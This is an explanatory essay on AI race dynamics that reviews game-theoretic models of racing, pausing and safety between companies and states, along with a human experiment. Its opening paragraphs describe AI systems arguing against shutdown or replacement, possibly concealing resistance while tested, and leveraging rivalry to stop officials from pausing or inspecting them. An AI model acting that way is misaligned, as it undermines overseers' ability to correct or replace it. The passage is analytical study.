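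Training can also change how a model responds to replacement. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on examples that treated their continued operation as worth protecting. The models then argued against shutdown or replacement in new conversations too, citing unfinished work and the loss of working relationships. Developers can presumably also train the opposite attitude, and the low rates in October suggest that some recent models have it.

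This is a good reason to doubt that resistance is inevitable. It is less reassuring when a system is capable enough to recognise that it is being tested, because training rewards the behaviour developers can see. A system that accepted replacement and one that was waiting for a better opportunity to resist might be rewarded equally.

### Who would control the winner?

If all three premises held for a leading system, the country that won the race might not control the system it had built. The United States could be a year ahead of China and still depend on a system that was working for neither country. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, the White House shuts Agent-4 down for this reason, even though doing so could give China the lead.

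Rivalry would also give such a system a way to protect itself. It could tell its government that replacing it, or pausing to inspect it, would let the other side win. That claim might be true, and officials who relied on the system for intelligence about the rival would have trouble checking it. Governments would need sources of information that did not pass through the AI, including some contact with each other.

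In a faster race, more systems would face replacement, though each would have less time to prepare a response. If Salib is right, it might be harder to turn a lead into an intelligence explosion, because the systems doing the research would have a reason to hold back. A government whose project slowed down for this reason might blame a chip shortage and give the same system more chips.

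## Does a close rival make a developer less careful?

Aschenbrenner expects a state that is two years ahead to pause for safety, and one that is only two months ahead to rush. Researchers have studied this choice mainly with mathematical models in which a developer can gain speed by giving up some safety. In most of them, a close rival makes developers less careful, at least when a small advantage decides who wins. The models conflict on whether more competitors make the problem worse, and on whether knowing how close their rivals are helps developers. There is much less evidence from human behaviour.

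### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

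A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capability ranges from 0 to µ, so a larger µ makes skill matter more compared with cutting corners. If µ is 1.5, a team that drops all its precautions gains 1 point, which is two thirds of that range.

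Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when a laboratory knew its own resources but not how hard the problem was. If every team chooses the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its own victory is worth s and a rival's is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing gains it se. The average benefit is εse/µ.
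- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The average cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so each team chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), capped at 1. With two teams (n = 2), full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1.5, the safety level is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25 percent.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', the equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), which in the example is x/2. A weak team loses little by cutting corners, because lower safety hurts it only if it wins. The strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses 0.75, the same level every team chose without knowing its own capability. All weaker teams choose less. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk rises to 50 percent.

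If everyone knows all the capabilities, the winner's safety depends only on the gap between the two strongest teams, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has a reason to overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e, and the leader keeps its safety at Δ/e to prevent this. (If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can afford complete safety.)

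With full enmity, a leader that is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40 percent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.1 ahead accepts a 90 percent risk. This is a formal version of Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead provides a margin for safety. The lead in the example averages 0.5, which would imply a 50 percent risk, but any lead above 1 brings no extra safety, so the overall risk is about 52 percent.

### Why information hurts

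The difference between 50 and 52 percent is small because two large effects nearly cancel out. Suppose two teams both have a capability of 1.4. If each knows only its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.7 and the risk is 30 percent. If they learn that they are equally capable, each has a reason to take fewer precautions than the other until neither takes any, and disaster is certain. But if one team has a capability of 1.4 and the other 0.4, public information removes the danger, because a leader that is a full point ahead can choose complete safety without falling behind.

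The number of teams and the enmity between them matter more than this. With µ still at 1.5, the risks are:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every case, and makes it slightly safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Going from two teams to five raises the risk throughout the table, but the effect reverses if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. When the importance of skill (µ) is 6 and the enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners there, and a weak team is less likely to beat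 four rivals than one.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage, which is why two evenly matched teams will give up all safety for a tiny edge. Only the winner can cause a disaster. Each team makes a single choice, and no team can drop out or make an agreement with the others.

### Races with some luck

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this model but lets the weaker side sometimes win. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m measures how decisive an advantage is. A state that is 0.1 ahead has a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 2, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

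Risk usually rises with m, because when m is low there is less point in sacrificing safety for an advantage that may not matter. When luck plays a large part, two level states no longer have a reason to abandon every precaution, but a state that discovers it is far ahead can still be more careful. In an illustration with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is above about 6. Publishing more about each side's progress would therefore reduce the danger in a race that depends a lot on luck. It could increase the danger near an intelligence explosion, if even a small lead were then decisive.

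Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. In the example where nobody knows either side's capability, their formula gives a risk of 62.5 percent instead of 25 percent if both sides' precautions count equally and luck plays no part. Each side's own precautions now give it only half as much protection, so it takes fewer of them. This version seems closer to AI, where a company in second place may still build a dangerous system.

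They illustrate the model with historical races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 the American total was over 1,000. Albert Einstein later said that he would not have helped the atomic bomb along if he had known Germany would fail to build one. These cases show that states speed up when they overestimate a rival. The cases are weaker evidence about safety, since a state can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

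A distant rival can be more dangerous than a close one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which presents an earlier model, found that the behaviour of the state that is behind depends on how hostile the two sides are. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A comfortable lead might therefore make the leader more careful and a very hostile follower more reckless.

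### How many competitors?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe.

In their model, a company also expects to gain by achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies expect AGI to do them more harm than good on average, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when the number of companies is below the critical level, they use enough of those resources on safety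 to make the outcome less dangerous.

One of the three, Mattias Polborn, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about numbers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that every developer brings a product to market and that looser restrictions make a product more competitive. If any product goes beyond an unknown safe limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A developer that is stricter than its most reckless rival therefore loses customers without making anybody safer, so all end up as reckless as that rival.

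Two developers are more reckless than one in this model, but adding more competitors usually makes things better. When N developers are level, the gain from loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N². This factor falls from 0.25 for two developers to 0.16 for five, because a small improvement is less likely to decide a race with more competitors. The danger of setting off a catastrophe hardly changes with the number of developers, so a race between two is the worst case if they value winning much less than they fear a catastrophe.

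In the 2026 paper's model, an extra competitor divides the same resources among more companies, whereas in the 2025 paper's model it reduces what each developer can win by taking a risk. Neither result settles whether the United States should merge its AI companies into one national project. A merger would reduce the number of competitors at home but leave the contest with China as a race between two.

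Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure why competing companies go too fast. Each gains a prize by arriving first but bears only part of the harm that its speed might cause. In Gan's example, three companies race through the same 18 months of accelerating progress as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit, set to maximise their joint payoff, would extend this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent, because safety research would have more time to reduce the danger.

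Removing the contest for the prize would close more than 90 percent of the gap between those two probabilities. It would close less if each company were first made to bear all the harm it causes, and the average over the two orders is 65 percent. If the race starts with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, that average is 44 percent. Gan also finds that each company races harder as the number of companies grows.

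Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the reward for being first until the three companies would choose to race at that speed. The calculation therefore estimates how much competition such a race would require, not how strongly companies actually compete.

Gan's model also has the unexpected result that if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common limit. This is consistent with the finding that information can hurt, because a team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues learns how strong its rivals are but cannot use their work, whereas Gan's companies share the technology itself. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private and would also help foreign rivals by publishing.

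A rival can even make a company delay a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes two companies that must decide whether to release similar AI systems now or later. An early release wins more customers, but it shows the other company whether the technology is safe. If private testing is unreliable, each may wait, hoping that its rival will take the risk. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the companies first release too early, then wait for each other, and finally both hold back, as they would if they cooperated.

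In the model, a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. That assumption may be reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but much less so for a superintelligence that has escaped control.

### Short races and long ones

A developer's care depends on how close the finish is, as well as how close the rival is. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of W steps in which developers earn a little at each step and a large prize B at the end. A safe developer pays for its precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one moves at a speed s greater than 1 (s is a speed here, not a safety level), but loses everything with probability p.

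In a short race, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way, so this comparison ignores those earnings. Two safe developers share the prize B after W steps, which gives each B/(2W) per step. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast but lose the prize with probability p, so each gets (1 − p)sB/(2W) per step on average. Both therefore do better when both are safe if p is greater than 1 − 1/s.

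But a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing, while the unsafe one gets (1 − p)sB/W. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet either kind. Over the two cases, a safe developer gets a total of B/(2W) and an unsafe one gets 3(1 − p)sB/(2W). The safe developer now does better only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would all be better off working safely but tend to cut corners. Regulation helps most in this range. Above 78 percent, the danger is enough to make developers careful, and below 33 percent, they earn more by taking the risk.

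In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, and developers can be more cautious than is good for them. With the payoffs that Han and colleagues use, if half of all violations are detected and cost the violator that step's income, safety is the better strategy for a developer however small the risk of disaster. Yet the developers would jointly earn more by taking chances whenever that risk was below one third. These calculations count only the developers' gains and losses. Including harm to the public would strengthen the case for caution in both kinds of race.

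Who competes with whom can also matter. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with a few developers competing against many others and most competing against only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common, because developers copied successful competitors and those with many competitors had a lot of influence. This effect is of little help in a race between two states, because neither has other competitors to copy.

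### An experiment with human players

Han later helped test a version of this game on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. If the rival played Safe, a player earned 1 point for Safe and 2.4 for Unsafe. If the rival played Unsafe, the player earned 0.6 for Safe and 2 for Unsafe.

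The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the points.

A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser kept the points from each round whatever they had played, so playing Unsafe carried no such risk for a player who was going to lose anyway.

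If both players chose one option at the start and stuck to it, their average earnings would be:

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the choice is a trust dilemma, where Safe is better only if the rival also plays Safe. If players can react to each other, they benefit at 90 percent from starting with Safe and then copying the rival.

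Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected each person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe. Both predictions failed. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, and people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both risk groups.

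Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. Its members played Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the 60 percent group (p = 0.027) and the 90 percent group (p = 0.016) in a comparison of all rounds. But they were recruited later, and 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

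Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns that might explain the choices. They ran their fullest analysis with and without each player's first move:

| What might predict an Unsafe choice | Without the first move | With the first move |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent just played Unsafe | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Each step ahead, after both players chose Safe | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
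| Change in the effect of being ahead if the player just chose Unsafe | 0.448 (p = 0.016) | 0.466 (p = 0.011) |

A positive coefficient means that people were more likely to play Unsafe. A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to 65 percent. This coefficient applies to a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position. By the same calculation, being one step behind after both players chose Safe would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent.

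The link with the opponent's last move is the stronger of the two main findings, but it depends on the method of analysis. It narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. That analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, and these differences may explain part of the link.

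The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title emphasises it. The effect was barely significant, and only in the version that included the first move. It applied to players who, like their rivals, had chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the last two coefficients add up to 0.17, so being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

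Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. The players also risked only their own earnings, whereas a disaster caused by one AI developer could harm its rivals and everybody else. People might be more careful if their choices endangered others, or they might be less careful because others would bear much of the harm, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' version with two dangerous developers.

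AI models have since played the same game, with up to five players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and found no consistent effect of adding competitors. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated what a choice was worth. Presenting the same game differently could also change how they played. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence about how companies or governments would behave.

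## When would rivals slow down together?

A trust dilemma has an equilibrium in which both sides hold back, but a payoff table does not show how two rivals already racing could reach it. One of them has to slow down first, and the other has to notice and respond. Several models from 2025 and 2026 describe when that would happen.

### Stopping where the rival can see it

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with two remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

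In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies improve a technology at the same constant speed until each decides to stop for good. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Every advance at the frontier also carries a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China.

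Suppose one company has stopped and the other has just caught up. If the second company continues a little longer, it would raise all its future profits by some percentage but risk losing them all. It should continue as long as the percentage gain is greater than the chance of that loss, and stop when the two are equal.

For example, suppose the gain after t years is 1/(1 + t) a year and the hazard is 0.02(1 + t). After three years the gain is 25 percent a year and the hazard is 8 percent, so continuing is worthwhile. The two are equal when (1 + t)² = 50, after about 6.1 years.

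Suppose both companies are still advancing at that point. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too, because a company whose rival has stopped no longer gains by going on. Neither therefore loses its position by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with perfect observation no equilibrium takes the technology past this point. They also prove that the companies go at least as far as one of them would if its rival had never started. In the example, a company's percentage gain does not depend on where its rival is, so the two limits are the same and both companies stop after 6.1 years.

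That may be much too late, because by then the companies have run a 39 percent risk of disaster and could have done better by stopping earlier. Suppose a rival's advance takes away half of what a company would gain from an equal advance of its own. When both advance together, each gains only half of 1/(1 + t), so they do best to stop together after four years, when the risk is 21 percent. But at that point either company would still gain by carrying on alone, so neither can count on the other to follow if it stops.

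Rivals stop later when winning matters more. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the companies compete for shares of a prize, and the hazard grows exponentially. If they split the prize evenly whatever happens, they stop when the risk of disaster reaches 22 percent. If a lead of one unit of progress raises a company's share from 50 to 73 percent, they may carry on until the risk reaches 78 percent. Two states that expected the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage might therefore be willing to stop only once disaster was almost certain.

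### Slow news and low trust

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During that delay, the company that stopped falls behind and still faces the risk from its rival's work. If the average delay is too long, neither company gains by stopping first, so racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, though stopping together may still be one too.

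In the main numerical example, disaster comes after one year of racing on average, and the longest tolerable delay in news reaching the rival is 15 years. (The model does not name a unit of time, so "years" is only for illustration.) With that delay, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of hearing the news before disaster strikes. Even that chance is worth taking, because a race yields about one year's profit, while a mutual stop yields profits indefinitely. The news has to travel faster when the race is less dangerous. With a hazard of 60 percent a year instead of 100, the longest tolerable delay falls to seven years.

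Learning quickly that a rival has stopped creates another problem, because each company would rather stop second and keep the small lead it gains before it hears the news. Both may therefore wait for the other to stop first. But a shorter delay reduces both this lead and how far they overshoot the stopping point.

The companies may also doubt each other's intentions. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that the rival is "crazy" and will never stop. In a race between states, this could be a government that does not believe superintelligence is dangerous. If the news takes two years on average and the other numbers stay the same, their formulas give three ranges:

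| Each side's belief that the other is willing to stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Willing rivals may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Willing rivals may stop at once, and the chance that they race until disaster is limited |

If each side thinks there is an even chance that the other is willing to stop, the chance that two willing rivals never stop is at most about 4 percent. The rivals in this example need so little trust because racing is almost certain to end in disaster soon. Two governments that thought the danger was smaller would need more trust.

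A modest improvement in monitoring can also make an agreement harder to reach, even when a large improvement would strengthen it. Suppose each side thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If it takes three years on average to confirm that a rival has stopped, willing rivals can still stop at the same moment. If it takes one year, they cannot, because each side loses little by racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither gets it. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a willing rival will soon follow.

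These results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when development stops. If existing systems remain dangerous, a company that stops still faces the present hazard and avoids only further increases in it. Fudenberg and Koh show that the companies' restraint then depends on how fast the hazard grows, and that a severe but constant hazard would not stop them. In the example where both stopped after 6.1 years, a company would gain by continuing for ever if existing systems remained dangerous, even if its rival had stopped.

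Stops are also final in the model, whereas a real pause in AI development would be easy to reverse. If a company could start again, the threat of a renewed race could persuade both companies to stop earlier than they otherwise would, but it could also keep the race going beyond the limit that applies when stops are final.

### Pacing instead of stopping

In September 2026 the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models companies that can change speed whenever they like. The model adds a safety threshold, the level of capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than companies can improve their systems. There is no danger while the most capable system is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is constant or growing, and it continues during a pause until safety research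 catches up.

Companies pace if they advance no faster than the threshold. Whether they do depends on the hazard they would face by racing ahead:

- If the hazard is low, they race.
- If it is moderate, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

To find the boundaries, suppose a year of full-speed development multiplies a company's profit by 2.7, while a year of its rival's development cuts that profit by 61 percent. If both race for a year, these effects nearly cancel, and each company's profit grows by about 5 percent. Suppose also that the safety threshold rises half as fast as the companies can advance.

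If both pace, their profits grow by about 2.5 percent a year. When the annual hazard is below 2.5 percent, the extra growth is worth the danger, and the companies would race even if they could coordinate. A leader that slows to the speed of the threshold gives up profit growth of 50 percent a year. When the hazard is above 50 percent, slowing down is worthwhile for a while even if the rival keeps racing. Between 2.5 and 50 percent, a company should pace if its rival will and race otherwise.

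The width of this middle range depends on how much each company loses when its rival advances. If a rival's progress did no harm, the range would disappear, and each company would simply compare the danger with its own gain. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries:

| Annual hazard above the threshold | Threshold rises at half of full speed | Threshold rises at nine tenths of full speed |
|---|---|---|
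| 1% | Racing | Racing or pacing |
| 5% | Racing or pacing | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | Racing or pacing | Pacing |
| 60% | Pacing | Pacing |

Safety research therefore makes a given system less dangerous and also lets companies that pace themselves advance faster, so they give up less by pacing.

A leader that paces may still lose its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, the leader waits while a follower races until it draws level. In one of their examples, slowing down is worthwhile for the leader if the follower then paces too, but if the follower resumes racing, the leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had never slowed down. A leader already far above the safety threshold may keep racing forever, because safety research would take too long to catch up.

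### Hidden capabilities

A company's best system may stay secret for months. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model so that rivals see a system only when its developer releases it. A company can then break an agreement to pace and build a lead before anyone responds. If the hazard is too low for pacing, ending this secrecy doesn't help. If the hazard is high enough, pacing survives any delay. For hazards in between, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.

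With the numbers above and profits discounted at 10 percent a year, an annual hazard of 5 percent allows a delay of about seven and a half months, and a hazard of 10 percent allows about 19 months. The agreement can withstand more secrecy when the danger is greater, because a company that breaks it can expect less time to profit from its lead.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting independent evaluators work inside them. But in their model, every system eventually becomes public and brings neither profit nor danger until then. A state could use a secret system to speed up its research or prepare a cyberattack without ever releasing it.

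### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a very different model, which suggests that even an enormous shared danger would not slow a race. Two states are about to deploy AGI. The first to deploy wins the prize if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the state that waited suffers the same catastrophe as the one that deployed.

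Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the harm a catastrophe does to each state, and I the cost of deploying it. If the second state gets none of the prize, the payoffs are:

- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Being second: −(1 − π)D

The expected harm from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state subtracts one from the other. Deploying first is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I, however large the catastrophe would be.

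Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10 and each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If AGI is worth 30, the first state to deploy expects to lose 6, but a state that lets its rival deploy first expects to lose 20. Both states therefore rush to deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region".

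| Harm to each state | A state would rather be first than second if AGI is worth more than | Being first is worth more than nothing if AGI is worth more than | The two states together gain if AGI is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

A tenfold increase in harm leaves the first threshold where it was. It only widens the range in which states deploy at a loss.

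A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, being first reduces the expected harm by 10 in the example with D = 100. That reduction alone is enough to justify deployment, so the state would deploy even an AGI that was otherwise worth nothing to it. By the same logic, an accident that made everyone more afraid of AGI could speed up the race.

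Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not launch a nuclear attack normally survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive attacking becomes. In the race Tan describes, waiting does not protect a state from its rival's mistakes.

One remedy is to penalize the first state for deploying an unsafe system. The penalty would have to be twice the harm D to make that state as cautious as the two states together would want, which Tan accepts is impossible for a global catastrophe. Another remedy is to share the prize. Giving the second state 40 percent would be enough with D at 100, but it would need about 49 percent with D at 1,000. Aschenbrenner also wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence, but only after the United States had won. A state will stop rushing only if it believes the offer beforehand.

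### Four situations for two states

Roussel and colleagues model states that choose once between pausing and racing. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 percent risk of losing control of its system if it wins, a figure based on surveys of researchers. The outcome also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much winning is worth, how certain it is that the more capable state will win, and how bad losing control would be.

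This produces four situations. In *Preemption* both states race, and in *Safe Harmony* both pause. In *Trust* each will pause if the other does. In *Subversion* the leader pauses while the follower races.

The thresholds in the paper's appendix show how these situations are related. In this example, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and capability usually decides the race. Racing while a rival pauses gives an advantage worth 0.15 points of capability, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead would still be 0.05 ahead if it paused and its rival kept racing.

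| Harm from losing control | States level | One state 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Each pauses if the other does | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 5 | Each pauses if the other does | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When the harm is 2, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states race. If it pauses while the follower races, its chance falls to 62 percent, but the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 percent to about 6 percent. The leader accepts this exchange out of self-interest. The follower's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent, which is enough to justify the danger it faces.

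When the harm is 5, a mutual pause is easier if one state has a clear lead than if the two are equal. The leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower, seeing this, prefers to pause too. Two equal states would still have to trust each other. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives room for caution, although the leader in this case pauses because it fears a catastrophe, not because it can pause without losing its lead.

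The chosen figure of 15 percent sets both the danger of racing and the speed it brings. If racing were very dangerous but only slightly faster, the case for pausing would be much stronger. States also act on the harm they expect, which may be very different from the actual harm. Roussel and colleagues point to expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that this expectation is rising. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 to 2025, and it doesn't measure what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe.

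### One company's restraint and a common rule

A binding rule could greatly slow a race between companies. In Gan's calibration for three companies, a common limit on research lengthens the race from 18 months to 69.

The common limit is close to a complete halt. Each company would cut the share of its computing power spent on improving its systems from 50 percent to 0.06 percent. Progress would continue only because computing power doubles every six months, growing about 2,900-fold in 69 months. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 6 percent if the companies spent 5 percent of their computing power on safety, and to about 4 percent if they spent 25 percent.

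If one company alone cut its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement a common rule would bring. A rule that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, such as the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, does not slow the race in this model.

These figures all start from scenario values, so none of them is a forecast. If the race began with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the same equations would give about 48 months under a common rule instead of 69. In the main case, a rule that could delay the result by at most 12 months would leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. The calculation therefore supports a common rule over individual restraint much better than it supports any particular length of pause.

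### How long an agreement between countries could last

A domestic rule could increase the danger if a foreign rival keeps racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader's project safer but raises the chance of catastrophe worldwide. The ceiling slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up to a system that is already powerful and dangerous.

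Suppose instead that the two countries agree to pause and to monitor each other. One could still make progress in secret, so the other needs enough time to detect it and respond. In the example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, that help shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

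If both countries keep buying chips during the pause, the follower would need less and less time to catch up by cheating, because a secret project could use more computing power each month while the gap in capability stayed the same. After 24 months of the pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. The less time catching up takes, the more monitoring the countries need to discourage cheating. Eventually the monitoring would cost more than they gain from the agreement.

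| Conditions | How long both countries still gain from the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

These results again depend on scenario values, including assumed national payoffs, but they show a problem for any long pause. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, almost twice as long as the best case in the table. Limiting new chips would make the danger grow more slowly, because it comes from computing power that accumulates while research is paused.

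Two similar countries have less time than a leader and a weak follower. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, equal states need trust to pause, while a clear leader might pause on its own. Chip controls may therefore make a later agreement easier to keep, but they also give the weaker country less reason to believe the stronger one wants an agreement.

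### Which models fit states?

Tan seems to disagree with Fudenberg and Koh about whether the threat of a shared catastrophe can stop a race. Both models have two rivals who would suffer the same disaster, but they differ in what happens when one holds back. In Tan's game, the other deploys anyway, so waiting offers no protection. In Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model, the other sees that its rival has stopped and no longer gains by continuing, so one side's restraint removes the danger for both.

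Tan's numbers also allow a peaceful outcome, which the comparison leaves out. When AGI is worth 30, a state expects to lose 6 by deploying first, 20 by being second, and nothing if neither state deploys. A state that was sure its rival would hold back would therefore hold back too, which makes this a trust dilemma. The same is true throughout the suicide region, because even the first state to deploy expects a loss there. A larger catastrophe widens that region, and with it the range of cases in which two states that trusted each other would both wait, but it doesn't create that trust.

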